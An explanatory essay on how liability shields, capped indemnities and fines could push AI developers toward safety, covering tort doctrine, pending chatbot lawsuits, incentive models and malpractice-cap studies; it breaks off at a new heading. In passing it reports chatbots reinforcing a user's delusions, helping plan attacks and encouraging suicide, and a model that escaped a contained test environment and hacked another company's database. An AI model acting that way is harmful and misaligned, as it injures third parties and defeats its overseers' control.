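# Liability shields, capped indemnities and penalties as ways to require safety measures from AI developers

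## What developers already owe and what a law can change

Legislatures can use liability shields, capped indemnities and penalties to make developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopt safety measures. A liability shield is a legal rule that stops or limits lawsuits against a developer for harm its model causes. An indemnity is a promise to pay damages that another party owes, and a capped indemnity covers them only up to a set amount. In these proposals, the government usually makes that promise. A penalty is what a developer owes the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. Most current proposals are American, and many are still bills or drafts.

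Shields and indemnities both change an injured person's existing right to sue. That right comes mainly from tort law, the branch of civil law under which people who wrongfully injure others must compensate them. American tort law is mostly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case, so it applies to a new technology before any legislature acts. A shield's value to a developer therefore depends on how often the developer would lose in court without one, which nobody knows yet. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, left the question for courts, agencies and legislatures to work out over time, and at the end of 2026 they are still doing so.

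### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a man spends several weeks telling a chatbot that his neighbour is plotting against him. The chatbot's replies support the belief and, when he asks, help him work out when she will be alone. He attacks her, and she spends a month in hospital. She can sue him, but he is judgment-proof, meaning he can't pay the damages a court could award. The developer has money. She has never used the chatbot or accepted its terms of service.

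The facts in this example are invented, but they resemble those alleged in real lawsuits. A California state case described in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) depends on whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams. In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025.

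The neighbour's most natural claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. She has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, because it covers every activity that poses foreseeable risks of injury to others. A duty to the neighbour is harder to establish when another person's crime caused her injury, because American courts are generally reluctant to hold one party liable for failing to stop another's deliberate violence. OpenAI relies on this reluctance in the Florida litigation. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's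 Crimes*, the company told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The neighbour's lawyers would reply that she is complaining of the developer's own act, which was to release a system that helped the attacker. Whether the developer owed her a duty depends largely on which description the judge accepts.

A second way to frame the duty is as negligent entrustment, the tort of giving something dangerous to a person one has reason to think is unfit to have it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint Edelson PC filed in San Francisco for a woman who says a ChatGPT user is a danger to her, opens with this claim. The theory fits cases where a developer had warnings about a particular user and left the account open, but it is little help to a victim whose attacker never came to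 the company's notice.

To show breach, the neighbour has to say what a careful developer would have done differently, such as testing the model on conversations with deluded users or cutting this user off. Juries have no settled professional standard for deciding how much of that is enough. The developer also holds the evidence, though courts can order it to hand that evidence over. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge in the Doe case gave OpenAI a matter of days to give the man's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers. A developer that followed good industry practice can present that as evidence of reasonable care, but the jury may still find against it. Under a safe harbour, which is a liability shield that a developer gets only by meeting stated conditions, the same conduct would protect the developer instead of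 only supporting its defence.

Causation is probably the weakest step. The man might have attacked her anyway, and he could have learned her routine by looking out of his window. Even if the attack would not have happened without the chatbot, a court may hold that his decision to commit a crime broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and her injury. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously, but it does not stop them from arguing that the attacker's own decision broke the chain.

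The neighbour's broken bones clearly count as damage, because negligence law has always compensated physical injury. Her case would be much weaker if the man had used the chatbot to cheat her out of her savings, or only to terrify her, because the law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. People with such losses look to other torts. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit that the insurer Nippon Life filed in Illinois in March 2026 over a person who used ChatGPT to conduct litigation without a lawyer. The insurer pleads interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law.

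### The same injury as a product liability claim

If she sued under product liability, she might not have to prove that the developer was careless. Some product liability is strict, which means the defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. She would argue that the chatbot's design was defective, or that the developer failed to warn of its dangers.

She must first show that the software is a product. American courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal piece on cases much like hers, gives this as the reason strict liability may fail. The strongest authority for treating software as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a companion chatbot. In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss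 the design-defect claim and, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) recounts, rejected the argument that software can never be a product. The judge drew on suits over social media addiction, in which courts had begun to look at how a platform's design functions and give less weight to its label. *Garcia* does not bind state courts, though, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

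The injured neighbour must then show that the product was defective. One common test is whether it performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suicide case, rely on it. The test fits her case less well than one in which the user died, because the consumer in her case got what he wanted. Bystanders like her can generally sue over defective products, and courts have other tests that weigh a design's risks against its benefits. But Ramakrishnan's complaint that product law gives too much weight to the consumer's interests and too little to everyone else's applies directly to her case.

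Unlike negligence, product liability also depends on goods entering commerce, so it applies poorly, if at all, to models that a company runs only internally, stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and many models that developers give away. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. The episode involved no sale by OpenAI, so a victim would be better off pleading negligence.

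A plaintiff who proves that the product is defective still has to prove causation. The developer can also answer both claims with the defence that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. OpenAI has made this argument in the suit over the Florida shooting, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply that the company cannot use the amendment to shield its own conduct.

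### How far the courts have got by December 2026

Courts have decided little beyond which cases may go forward and where. The parties settled *Garcia* and four related suits against Character.AI in January 2026, before *Garcia* reached a jury. The leading decision in the field is therefore a ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In February 2026 the Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question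 in them. OpenAI says it is a service. The families say that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects. A ruling from Schulman would matter beyond these cases because it would cover dozens of claims against the best-known chatbot. Until he rules, anyone drafting a shield cannot know how much liability it would remove.

Other rulings are even narrower. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause a suit over Soelberg's own suicide while the state case about his mother continued, because he doubted the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He did not rule on the merits. People are still suing over the Florida shooting. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reported a new suit by a survivor, Reese Gourley, in August.

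State governments have also started to sue OpenAI, on different grounds. Florida sued in June, and eight other state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state could in principle win on that charge without a court deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed a duty to a stranger, because the charge concerns what the company told the public. A liability shield that blocks only private tort suits would therefore not stop these nine cases.

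### Ramakrishnan's case for building on negligence

Most scholars who have written about AI and tort law want something stricter than negligence, but Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with amendments. His main objection to strict liability is that it may discourage developers from releasing models that do more good than harm. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws helps thousands of organisations fix their systems but also helps some criminals break in. A strictly liable developer pays for the break-ins but earns only a fraction of what the repairs are worth to society, so it may withhold or cripple the model. Under negligence, a court can consider those benefits when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable. Ramakrishnan also rejects treating the developer as an employer who answers for an employee's torts, because a model is not a legal person and a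 court would have difficulty saying what tort it committed.

Ramakrishnan concedes two weaknesses in current negligence law, one of which he calls the "remedial black hole". If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress, there may be nobody liable, because the harm is financial or emotional and the developer owed no duty to avoid it. A human who did the same would have committed a tort or a crime. He would have courts borrow from the rules that apply to people, so that developers owe a duty to take care not to release systems whose behaviour would be unlawful in a person.

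The other weakness is that plaintiffs must prove breach. When a chatbot urges a teenager towards suicide, it seems odd to require the parents to hire experts and search the developer's files for the particular careless decision. Ramakrishnan expects that such parents would usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. He worries about the expense, which lowers what they can get in a settlement and may stop them from suing at all. He cites the *Garcia* ruling as early support for his view that parents would find the evidence, but the support is thin because plaintiffs facing a motion to dismiss only have to allege facts, not prove them.

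Ramakrishnan's remedy is a behavioural malfunction doctrine, which would let a plaintiff go to the jury just by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. Courts already allow a similar inference of negligence when, for example, a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. A bolder version would create a rebuttable presumption, so that the court would treat the developer as negligent unless it proved that it took care. Ramakrishnan offers several tests for a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or that goes against what the developer specifically intended.

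The doctrine would help the injured neighbour, though less than it would help the parents. Encouraging a man's delusion looks like a malfunction by any of these measures. Telling him when people on his street usually leave for work may not look like one, and the developer would argue that this was the part that mattered. These are a scholar's proposals to judges, but a legislature could enact them.

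Ramakrishnan thinks no liability rule, not even an improved negligence law, can keep the threat of liability from discouraging developers' research into what their models might do wrong. That research creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can later read to a jury. Everyone else depends on it, because developers know more about these systems than any regulator does. He calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must have power to check developers before harm occurs.

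### Rules before harm and liability after it

Lawyers call the two approaches *ex ante* and *ex post*. An ex ante rule tells a developer what to do in advance, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents, and the state can enforce it even if nobody has been hurt. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are ex ante laws. Ex post liability lets the developer choose its own precautions but makes it pay if they were inadequate and someone is harmed.

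The best short account of what liability adds is in Weil and Arnold's (2025) *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they sent to a panel advising California on frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments, but the opinions are Weil and Arnold's own. They argue that prescriptive rules impose costs immediately, so a legislature needs broad agreement that the danger is real and needs to know which precautions work. For AI, it often lacks both. Liability can work without them because the more harm a company expects its model to do, the more it expects to pay, so its incentive to take precautions matches the risk without an official having to estimate it. Two people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can both accept liability, because the developer pays only if the disputed harm occurs, and a court then decides the case with the facts available.

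They compare liability to a carbon price, which makes emitters pay for the damage they do and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it. They say nobody can measure AI risk in advance well enough to tax it, but after a disaster it will generally be possible to tell whose system was involved. They think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to outsiders like the neighbour, who had no chance to bargain over the danger.

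From this, Weil and Arnold draw a warning about the subject of most current bills, a safe harbour for developers that publish reports and submit to outside checks. They argue that such protection would be historically unusual in exchange for such light duties, and would remove much of the incentive to take any precaution the statute does not list. This objection is serious where nobody knows which precautions to list, but weaker where regulators do know. It also assumes that courts will find causation and that the developer can pay, and the neighbour's case puts both assumptions in doubt. A company cannot pay more than everything it owns, and the damages from a catastrophe would exceed that. Ramakrishnan's point about buried research also counts against relying on liability alone. But Weil and Arnold want transparency and testing alongside tort law, and they object to trading one for the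 other.

### What each tool would do to the neighbour's claim

A legislature that does want to trade has three basic instruments.

- **Shield:** the neighbour cannot sue a developer whose model passed an approved safety audit before release.
- **Indemnity:** she sues and wins, the developer pays the first part of her damages, and the government pays the rest up to a fixed limit.
- **Penalty:** the state fines the developer for skipping the audit, and would do so even if the man had stayed at home.

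Shields differ in strength. The mildest creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the neighbour can overcome with evidence. An affirmative defence is stronger, because it defeats her claim if the developer proves in court that it met the shield's conditions. A liability cap lets her sue but limits what the developer can be made to pay for an event, whatever the harm. Some bills authorise private certifiers to test developers against safety standards. Congress can also pre-empt, or override, state law. Since tort law is state law, a single federal act could end claims like hers in all fifty states.

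Under an indemnity, the injured person can still bring a claim, but the government pays instead of the developer. The typical danger is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. An indemnity appeals to legislatures because the government can set conditions before it agrees to pay.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the options differently. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The stick is ordinary tort liability, which deters developers and compensates victims. The carrot is a safe harbour, which gives developers immunity from suit in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The net is no-fault compensation, which pays injured people from a fund without proof that anyone was to blame. The scheme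 includes neither fines nor a government indemnity. The classification is useful because it makes clear, as a list of incentives may not, that immunity on its own leaves the neighbour with her hospital bills and nobody but the man to sue.

The word "indemnity" causes a similar confusion. Software companies often promise business customers that they will cover certain legal claims arising from the product, and lawyers call those promises indemnities too. These private contracts move a loss from one company to another, usually for a price, and the neighbour is not a party to them. Weil and Arnold would let developers, business customers and users divide liability among themselves this way, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate. A government indemnity instead puts the loss on taxpayers, and only a legislature can decide to do that.

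## Working out how a shield, a cap or a fine changes spending on safety

Shields, indemnities and penalties affect a developer's precautions by changing what it expects to pay. Economists who study accident law have a standard model for working this out, and the version most useful to a legislature comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, supposes that a company picks its safety spending, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

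x + q·p(x)·L

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as safety spending x rises, and q is the chance that a court holds the company liable if one happens. L is what the company would then pay, which is the smallest of the harm, any legal cap and the company's assets.

The cost to society is x plus p(x) times the whole harm, because somebody bears the harm whether or not the company pays for it. If q is 1 and L equals the harm, the company's cost equals society's, and a company that cares only about its own money makes the choice that is best for society. Lowering q or L weakens its reason to spend. A complete shield removes the second term from the company's cost, a cap reduces L, an indemnity passes L to the government, and a fine adds another term.

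### One accident and two precautions

In an invented example, a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $10 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Measure A, perhaps a programme of testing before release, costs $20 million a year and lowers the chance to 0.5%. Adding measure B, perhaps closer monitoring of accounts, costs another $5 million a year and lowers the chance to 0.4%. Both are worth having, since A prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and B prevents another $10 million.

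We assume for now that liability is strict, the courts never miss a case, and the developer could pay the full $10 billion. The table gives the developer's yearly safety spending plus the damages, fines or fees it expects to pay, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Neither measure | A only | A and B | Developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 100 | 70 | 65 | A and B |
| Liability capped at $1 billion | 10 | 25 | 29 | Neither |
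| Unconditional shield | 0 | 20 | 25 | Neither |
| Shield conditional on A | 100 | 20 | 25 | A only |
| $1 million fine for lacking A, detected half the time, no liability | 0.5 | 20 | 25 | Neither |
| Free indemnity for all damages | 0 | 20 | 25 | Neither |
| Indemnity with a fee equal to expected damages | 100 | 70 | 65 | A and B |

Under the $1 billion cap, A costs $20 million but saves the developer only $5 million in expected damages. A would pay for itself only if the cap exceeded $4 billion, and B only if it exceeded $5 billion. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, Shavell (2005) concludes more generally that caps on damages lead to too little care and too much of the risky activity.

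The unconditional shield and the free indemnity have identical rows because the developer pays nothing under either. Victims bear the expected $100 million a year under the shield, while taxpayers bear it under the indemnity. The indemnity creates moral hazard because the developer would have bought both measures without it and now has no financial reason to buy either.

The fine fails because it is too small. An expected penalty of $500,000 will not persuade a developer to spend $20 million. If violations are detected half the time, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. Shavell's survey gives the general rule, which is to divide the proper amount by the probability that the wrongdoer will have to pay. Even a fine of that size would give the developer no reason to spend on B, because the developer owes it only for lacking A.

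A fine can be much smaller than the damages because it doesn't depend on an accident. A company that could never pay $10 billion may well be able to pay $40 million. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and administrative costs. The case for regulation is stronger when a company couldn't pay or would probably escape a lawsuit. The first point, knowledge, usually favours liability, because a regulator who can't tell one developer's risk from another's has to write a single rule for the average developer, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

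### Developers that could not pay

A developer worth $1 billion is in the position shown in the table's second row even if the legislature has never passed a cap. It can't lose more than it owns, so it treats a $10 billion judgment like a $1 billion one and buys neither measure. This is the judgment-proof problem. In the previous section, the neighbour's attacker could not pay. A developer's inability to pay matters more, because it affects how the developer behaves before anyone is hurt.

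Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility that has $100 million in assets and is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may spend too little on safety, and may even build a plant it should not build, because most of the potential loss would fall on other people.

Some AI companies are in this position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that liability is a weak threat to firms selling automated legal help, because many are young companies with little money and they often limit by contract what customers can claim. The largest developers are far richer, but a bad enough accident would exceed any company's assets. An expected government bailout also limits what a company believes it can lose, which Trout (2025) calls "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance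 Work?* Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the effect follows directly from the model, because a company that expects rescue behaves as if L were smaller.

### Where a conditional shield helps

Under full liability, the developer in the table buys both A and B. Under the shield conditional on A, it buys only A, because once A has secured the shield, B costs $5 million and saves the developer nothing. The state spends nothing, but expected harm rises from $40 million a year to $50 million. As far as liability goes, a developer with a conditional shield has no reason to do more than the listed measure, which is Weil and Arnold's objection to trading liability for a short list of duties.

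The effect of offering the shield also depends on how much liability it would remove. If a developer with $1 billion in assets expects to pay $10 million a year in damages when it takes no precautions, it will not spend $20 million on A to avoid them. It will decline the shield, and its spending on safety will not change.

| Most the developer could lose | Buys without the shield | Buys if offered the shield |
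|---|---|---|
| Under $2 billion | Neither | Neither |
| $2 billion to $4 billion | Neither | A only |
| $4 billion to $5 billion | A only | A only |
| Over $5 billion | A and B | A only |

The shield makes people safer only in the second row. In the third, the developer gets immunity for something it would have done anyway, and in the fourth, the public loses measure B because of the offer. Small companies with thin safety budgets, which the legislature might hope to attract, have the least to gain from the offer.

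These bands assume that courts always find the developer liable. If they don't, its incentives depend on q times L, where q is the chance that it is found liable. A developer that could pay the full $10 billion but expects to lose only three cases in ten has the same incentives as one that could pay $3 billion and always loses. Without a shield it buys neither measure, and with one it buys A. If it expected to lose fewer than two cases in ten, it would decline the shield. The argument for a conditional shield is therefore stronger if plaintiffs will usually fail to prove causation than if they will usually succeed, unless developers expect to lose so rarely that they would decline it.

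The comparison also changes if liability depends on negligence, as most of it probably does today. Suppose courts could determine that reasonable care required both A and B. A developer with both measures would then owe nothing even if the accident happened, so any company that stood to lose more than $2.5 billion would spend the $25 million on them. Under strict liability, a company would need to have $5 billion at stake before it bought both. Shavell proved in his 1986 paper that, in general, the incentive is stronger under negligence because proper care removes the liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes paying less likely.

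If negligence law worked that well, a shield conditional on A would improve matters only for developers with between $2 billion and $2.5 billion at stake, and every developer with more at stake would drop B to save $5 million. Courts are far from that precise about AI. Much of the case for a conditional shield therefore depends on whether a legislature can write a better list of safety measures than the courts would eventually produce.

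The shield affects whether the developer releases the model, as well as its choice between A and B. With the shield in place, outsiders still face $50 million of expected harm a year, which the developer ignores when deciding whether to release. Say the model earns $40 million a year before safety costs. Under full liability, the developer would face costs of at least $65 million and would keep the model off the market. Under the shield, it pays $20 million and releases it. Shavell's survey identifies the same flaw in negligence liability, under which companies that have taken due care do too much of the dangerous activity because they don't pay for the remaining harm. The release may still be worthwhile because, as Ramakrishnan points out, a developer collects only a fraction of a useful model's benefits. If the public gets another $100 million of value from this model, it is worth releasing,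 and full liability would have prevented that.

### An indemnity that tracks the risk

The indemnity in the table's last row gives the developer the same cover as the free one, but the developer pays a fee equal to the damages the government expects to pay. The fee is $100 million a year with no precautions, $50 million with A and $40 million with both. Each measure lowers the fee by more than the measure costs, so the developer buys both.

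A fee like this can influence companies that liability cannot. The $1 billion developer could not pay $10 billion after an accident, but it can probably find $40 million a year beforehand. In his survey, Shavell makes the same argument for a tax equal to expected harm. If a release of pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage, a firm with only $100,000 can still pay a $10,000 charge, which gives it the right incentive.

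The developer will not buy the indemnity voluntarily, though, because it would spend $65 million a year with the indemnity and both measures, and it expects to lose only $10 million without them. Most of the fee would buy protection for victims whom the developer could not have compensated. In Shavell's 1986 model, a company that weighs only average costs never buys fairly priced insurance when its assets are smaller than the harm. A company that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if its assets are above a certain level. The government would therefore have to make the indemnity compulsory or attach it to something the developer needs.

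Requiring developers to buy cover can backfire if officials cannot see what the developer is doing. If they charge every developer the same fee, a developer saves nothing by taking care, and because it now has full cover, it buys neither measure. Shavell found that such a company takes less care than it would with no insurance, when its own assets were at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, confirms that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot. He adds that the requirement may wrongly keep some companies with few assets out of an activity.

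More likely, officials can check A but not B, so they charge $50 million to any developer with A, whether or not it has B. The developer's total cost is $70 million with A alone and $75 million with both, so it stops at A, just as it would under the conditional shield. Charging for an indemnity leads the developer to add B only if the fee depends on whether it has B.

The government could also leave the developer to pay the first part of any damages. Trout lists this among the ways insurers limit moral hazard, along with monitoring, refusing cover, and refusing to pay a claim when the policyholder has broken the terms. This works only if the developer's share is large. If the developer paid the first $1 billion and the government covered the rest free of charge, the developer would face the same sum as under the $1 billion cap and would buy neither measure.

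### When weak rules reduce safety

The analysis so far has assumed a single developer. In practice, a company such as OpenAI often builds a general model, and a downstream firm adapts it for hospitals, banks or law offices. Both can add safety, and a legislature has to decide which of them to regulate. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that a mild requirement on the downstream firm can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no requirement.

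The model is a game with two moves. The developer first chooses how much performance and safety to build in, and the downstream firm then adds more of either. They share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. Each firm's cost grows with the square of what it adds, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulation in this model is a minimum level of safety.

In the simplest numerical version, the firms split revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the law then bars the downstream firm from selling a product with less than 0.4 units of safety. The unregulated product already exceeds that minimum.

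But the developer earns more by contributing nothing. If it contributes 0.25 as before, its half of the revenue from safety is 0.25, and it keeps 0.1875 after costs of 0.0625. If it contributes nothing, the downstream firm has to reach 0.4 alone to be allowed to sell, and the developer collects half of 0.4, which is 0.2, at no cost. So the developer stops contributing, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

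In this game, the law makes the product less safe only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer does better by carrying on as before. Above it, the product is safer than it was without a law, even if the downstream firm does all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game with costs of this kind has some minimum that backfires, provided both firms would have invested in performance and safety anyway. In their simulations, though, the range of such minimums was often small and the loss of safety modest.

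The trap disappears when the law regulates only the developer. Well-chosen minimums for both firms can work even better and raise both firms' profits. Each firm would be willing to spend more on safety if it could trust the other not to take advantage, and legal minimums provide that assurance. In the simple version, the firms' combined profit is highest when the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, double the unregulated level.

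The backfiring may not be general. In a newer model, from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), one developer supplies several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents and negotiate a fee for using the developer's AI. A safety minimum for these downstream firms never lowers total safety investment in this model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper, which uses simpler costs and doesn't model competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining alone can't explain the difference, because Laufer and colleagues also let their two firms negotiate the revenue split, under three bargaining rules, and still found backfiring.

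The timing of the bargain and the downstream firm's response probably matter more. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has invested, so the developer earns a higher fee for a safer AI system. The downstream firm also has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the developer. In the earlier model, an unregulated downstream firm adds the same amount of safety however safe the system it receives. Neither paper tries to establish which model better fits real cases, such as a hospital adapting a chatbot. Both papers are theoretical, and Laufer and colleagues warn against reading theirs as a policy recommendation. A cautious drafter can still avoid the problem by not putting a weak duty on deployers alone.

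### Reputation, racing and wrong guesses

The calculations with A and B leave out customers. If an accident would also cost the developer $6 billion in lost business, that loss would be large enough to justify buying both measures even under a complete shield. Reputation could therefore provide much of the incentive that the table attributes to liability. Shavell's survey explains when to expect this. Customers who can see how risky each company's product is will pay less for a dangerous one. If they know only the average risk, no company can charge more for being safer, so none has a reason to improve safety. A stranger like the neighbour in the previous section isn't buying anything, so her safety affects the price only if customers care about it.

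Trout points out that a disaster at one AI company could damage the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear power industry. Each company would then bear only part of the reputational loss that its own carelessness caused. Reputation is therefore a weaker substitute for liability in the accidents that worry a legislature most.

Racing raises the cost of precautions. Trout describes AI developers as competing for market share, which draws research away from safety, and notes that safety research has high upfront costs and that much of its benefit goes to rivals. Suppose that testing under measure A delays a release and loses the developer $60 million in sales, which raises the cost of A to $80 million. Even under full liability, the developer now buys neither measure, because doing nothing costs $100 million and buying both costs $125 million. A shield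 conditional on A still leads it to buy A, because $80 million is less than $100 million. For a rich developer in a race, a conditional shield can therefore produce more safety than full liability, which reverses the ranking in the first table.

Competition can also increase spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals. But more competitors also mean lower profits, which can reduce what each firm spends. The model covers frequent, smaller failures such as bad advice or abusive language and excludes catastrophes, so it is poor evidence about a $10 billion accident.

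The example's least realistic assumption is that the chance of disaster is known to be 1%. Nobody knows the chance that a given model will cause a disaster, so a developer acts on its own estimate. If it thinks the chance is 0.1%, and that the measures would cut it in the same proportions, full liability affects its spending just as the $1 billion cap did at 1%, and it buys neither measure. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among the founders of young companies. Shavell extended his 1983 model to cover this case and found that underestimating the risk compounds the effect of low assets or rare lawsuits. A regulator can correct for the underestimate by requiring the measure directly, but only if it has better information than the developer. If it is just as wrong about the risk, it would misprice an indemnity too.

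Courts also make mistakes, and these can lead developers to take more care. Suppose a developer with measure A has a 20% chance of losing its shield because a judge wrongly decides that its testing fell short. Its expected cost rises from $20 million to $30 million. If adding B made its compliance clearer and cut that chance to 5%, the expected cost with both would be $27 million, so the developer would buy B. Shavell's survey describes the same behaviour under negligence, where companies that fear an error often take more care than the law requires. A vague condition could therefore recover some of the safety lost under a precise one. But it would also make the shield worth less to developers, and those with only a little more than $2 billion at stake would stop applying for it.

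## What earlier limits on liability did to safety

If the calculations above are right, a company that expects to pay less for accidents will do less to prevent them. Economists have studied what happened after legislatures reduced what doctors, aircraft makers, websites and others have to pay, and the results are mixed. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) examined reviews of this research in fields from car accidents to pollution. In all but one field, it found no conclusive evidence on whether liability deters harmful behaviour. The exception is company directors. When insurance protects directors from shareholders' lawsuits, their companies are more likely to overpay for acquisitions and to restate their earnings.

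Many of these studies compare the change in places that passed a law with the change in places that didn't, a design called difference-in-differences. If injuries rise by 12% in states that capped damages and by 2% elsewhere, the researchers attribute the extra ten percentage points to the cap. They will be wrong if something else affected injuries in the capped states at the same time.

### Hospitals after caps on malpractice damages

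Economists have studied medical malpractice caps more than any other limit on liability. These caps usually limit only noneconomic damages, which cover pain, grief and similar losses, so an injured patient can still recover lost wages and medical bills in full.

Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted caps of this kind between 2003 and 2005. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable injuries after caps. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, gives figures from an early draft, which compared the five states with 26 that adopted no cap in the period. A broad range of preventable injuries gradually rose by 10% to 15%, but deaths did not noticeably increase.

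The main weakness is the measure of injury, which comes from hospital billing records and misses many cases. The injury count could rise without any decline in care if hospitals recorded their mistakes more frankly once they had less to fear from lawsuits. Zabinski and Black also concede that some other change in health care or regulation could be the real cause of the increase.

The size of the effect is also surprising, because malpractice law was a weak deterrent before the caps. Jotwell's review notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, that most doctors have insurance, and that premiums usually don't depend on a doctor's own record. So q, the chance in Shavell's formula of being held liable after an accident, was already tiny. Either the caps caused only part of the rise, or hospitals respond more to the fear of lawsuits than to the odds of facing one. There is some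 evidence that doctors respond this way.

Most other research on caps finds no harm to patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms and concluded that noneconomic caps reduce some kinds of treatment but do not generally worsen outcomes. They infer that doctors had been ordering unnecessary treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. A hospital association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but van Rooij and Brownlee, whose research was publicly funded, interpret the malpractice evidence similarly.

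These findings contradict Zabinski and Black less than they seem to. Many of the other studies counted deaths, and Zabinski and Black found no effect on deaths either. Courtemanche and Garuccio also acknowledge that a finding of "no effect" often means only that the estimate was too imprecise to detect one. They list another study in which more patients died from medical or surgical complications under caps.

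Active-duty patients in the US military cannot sue over malpractice by doctors on a base, so their care offers a test of complete immunity. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe research by Frakes and Gruber, who found that immunity led to fewer diagnostic procedures and lower inpatient spending, with no detectable effect on the health of mothers and babies. Military doctors answer to a chain of command, though, so these results may not apply to private companies.

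Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, studied both the standard of care the law sets for doctors and the damages it makes them pay. They found no decline in quality after caps on damages. But when states changed the legal definition of negligence to require better care, treatment seemed to improve, and Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a safe harbour, because it suggests that the wording of a standard can affect behaviour even where the size of the damages doesn't.

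### Nursing homes that could not be sued

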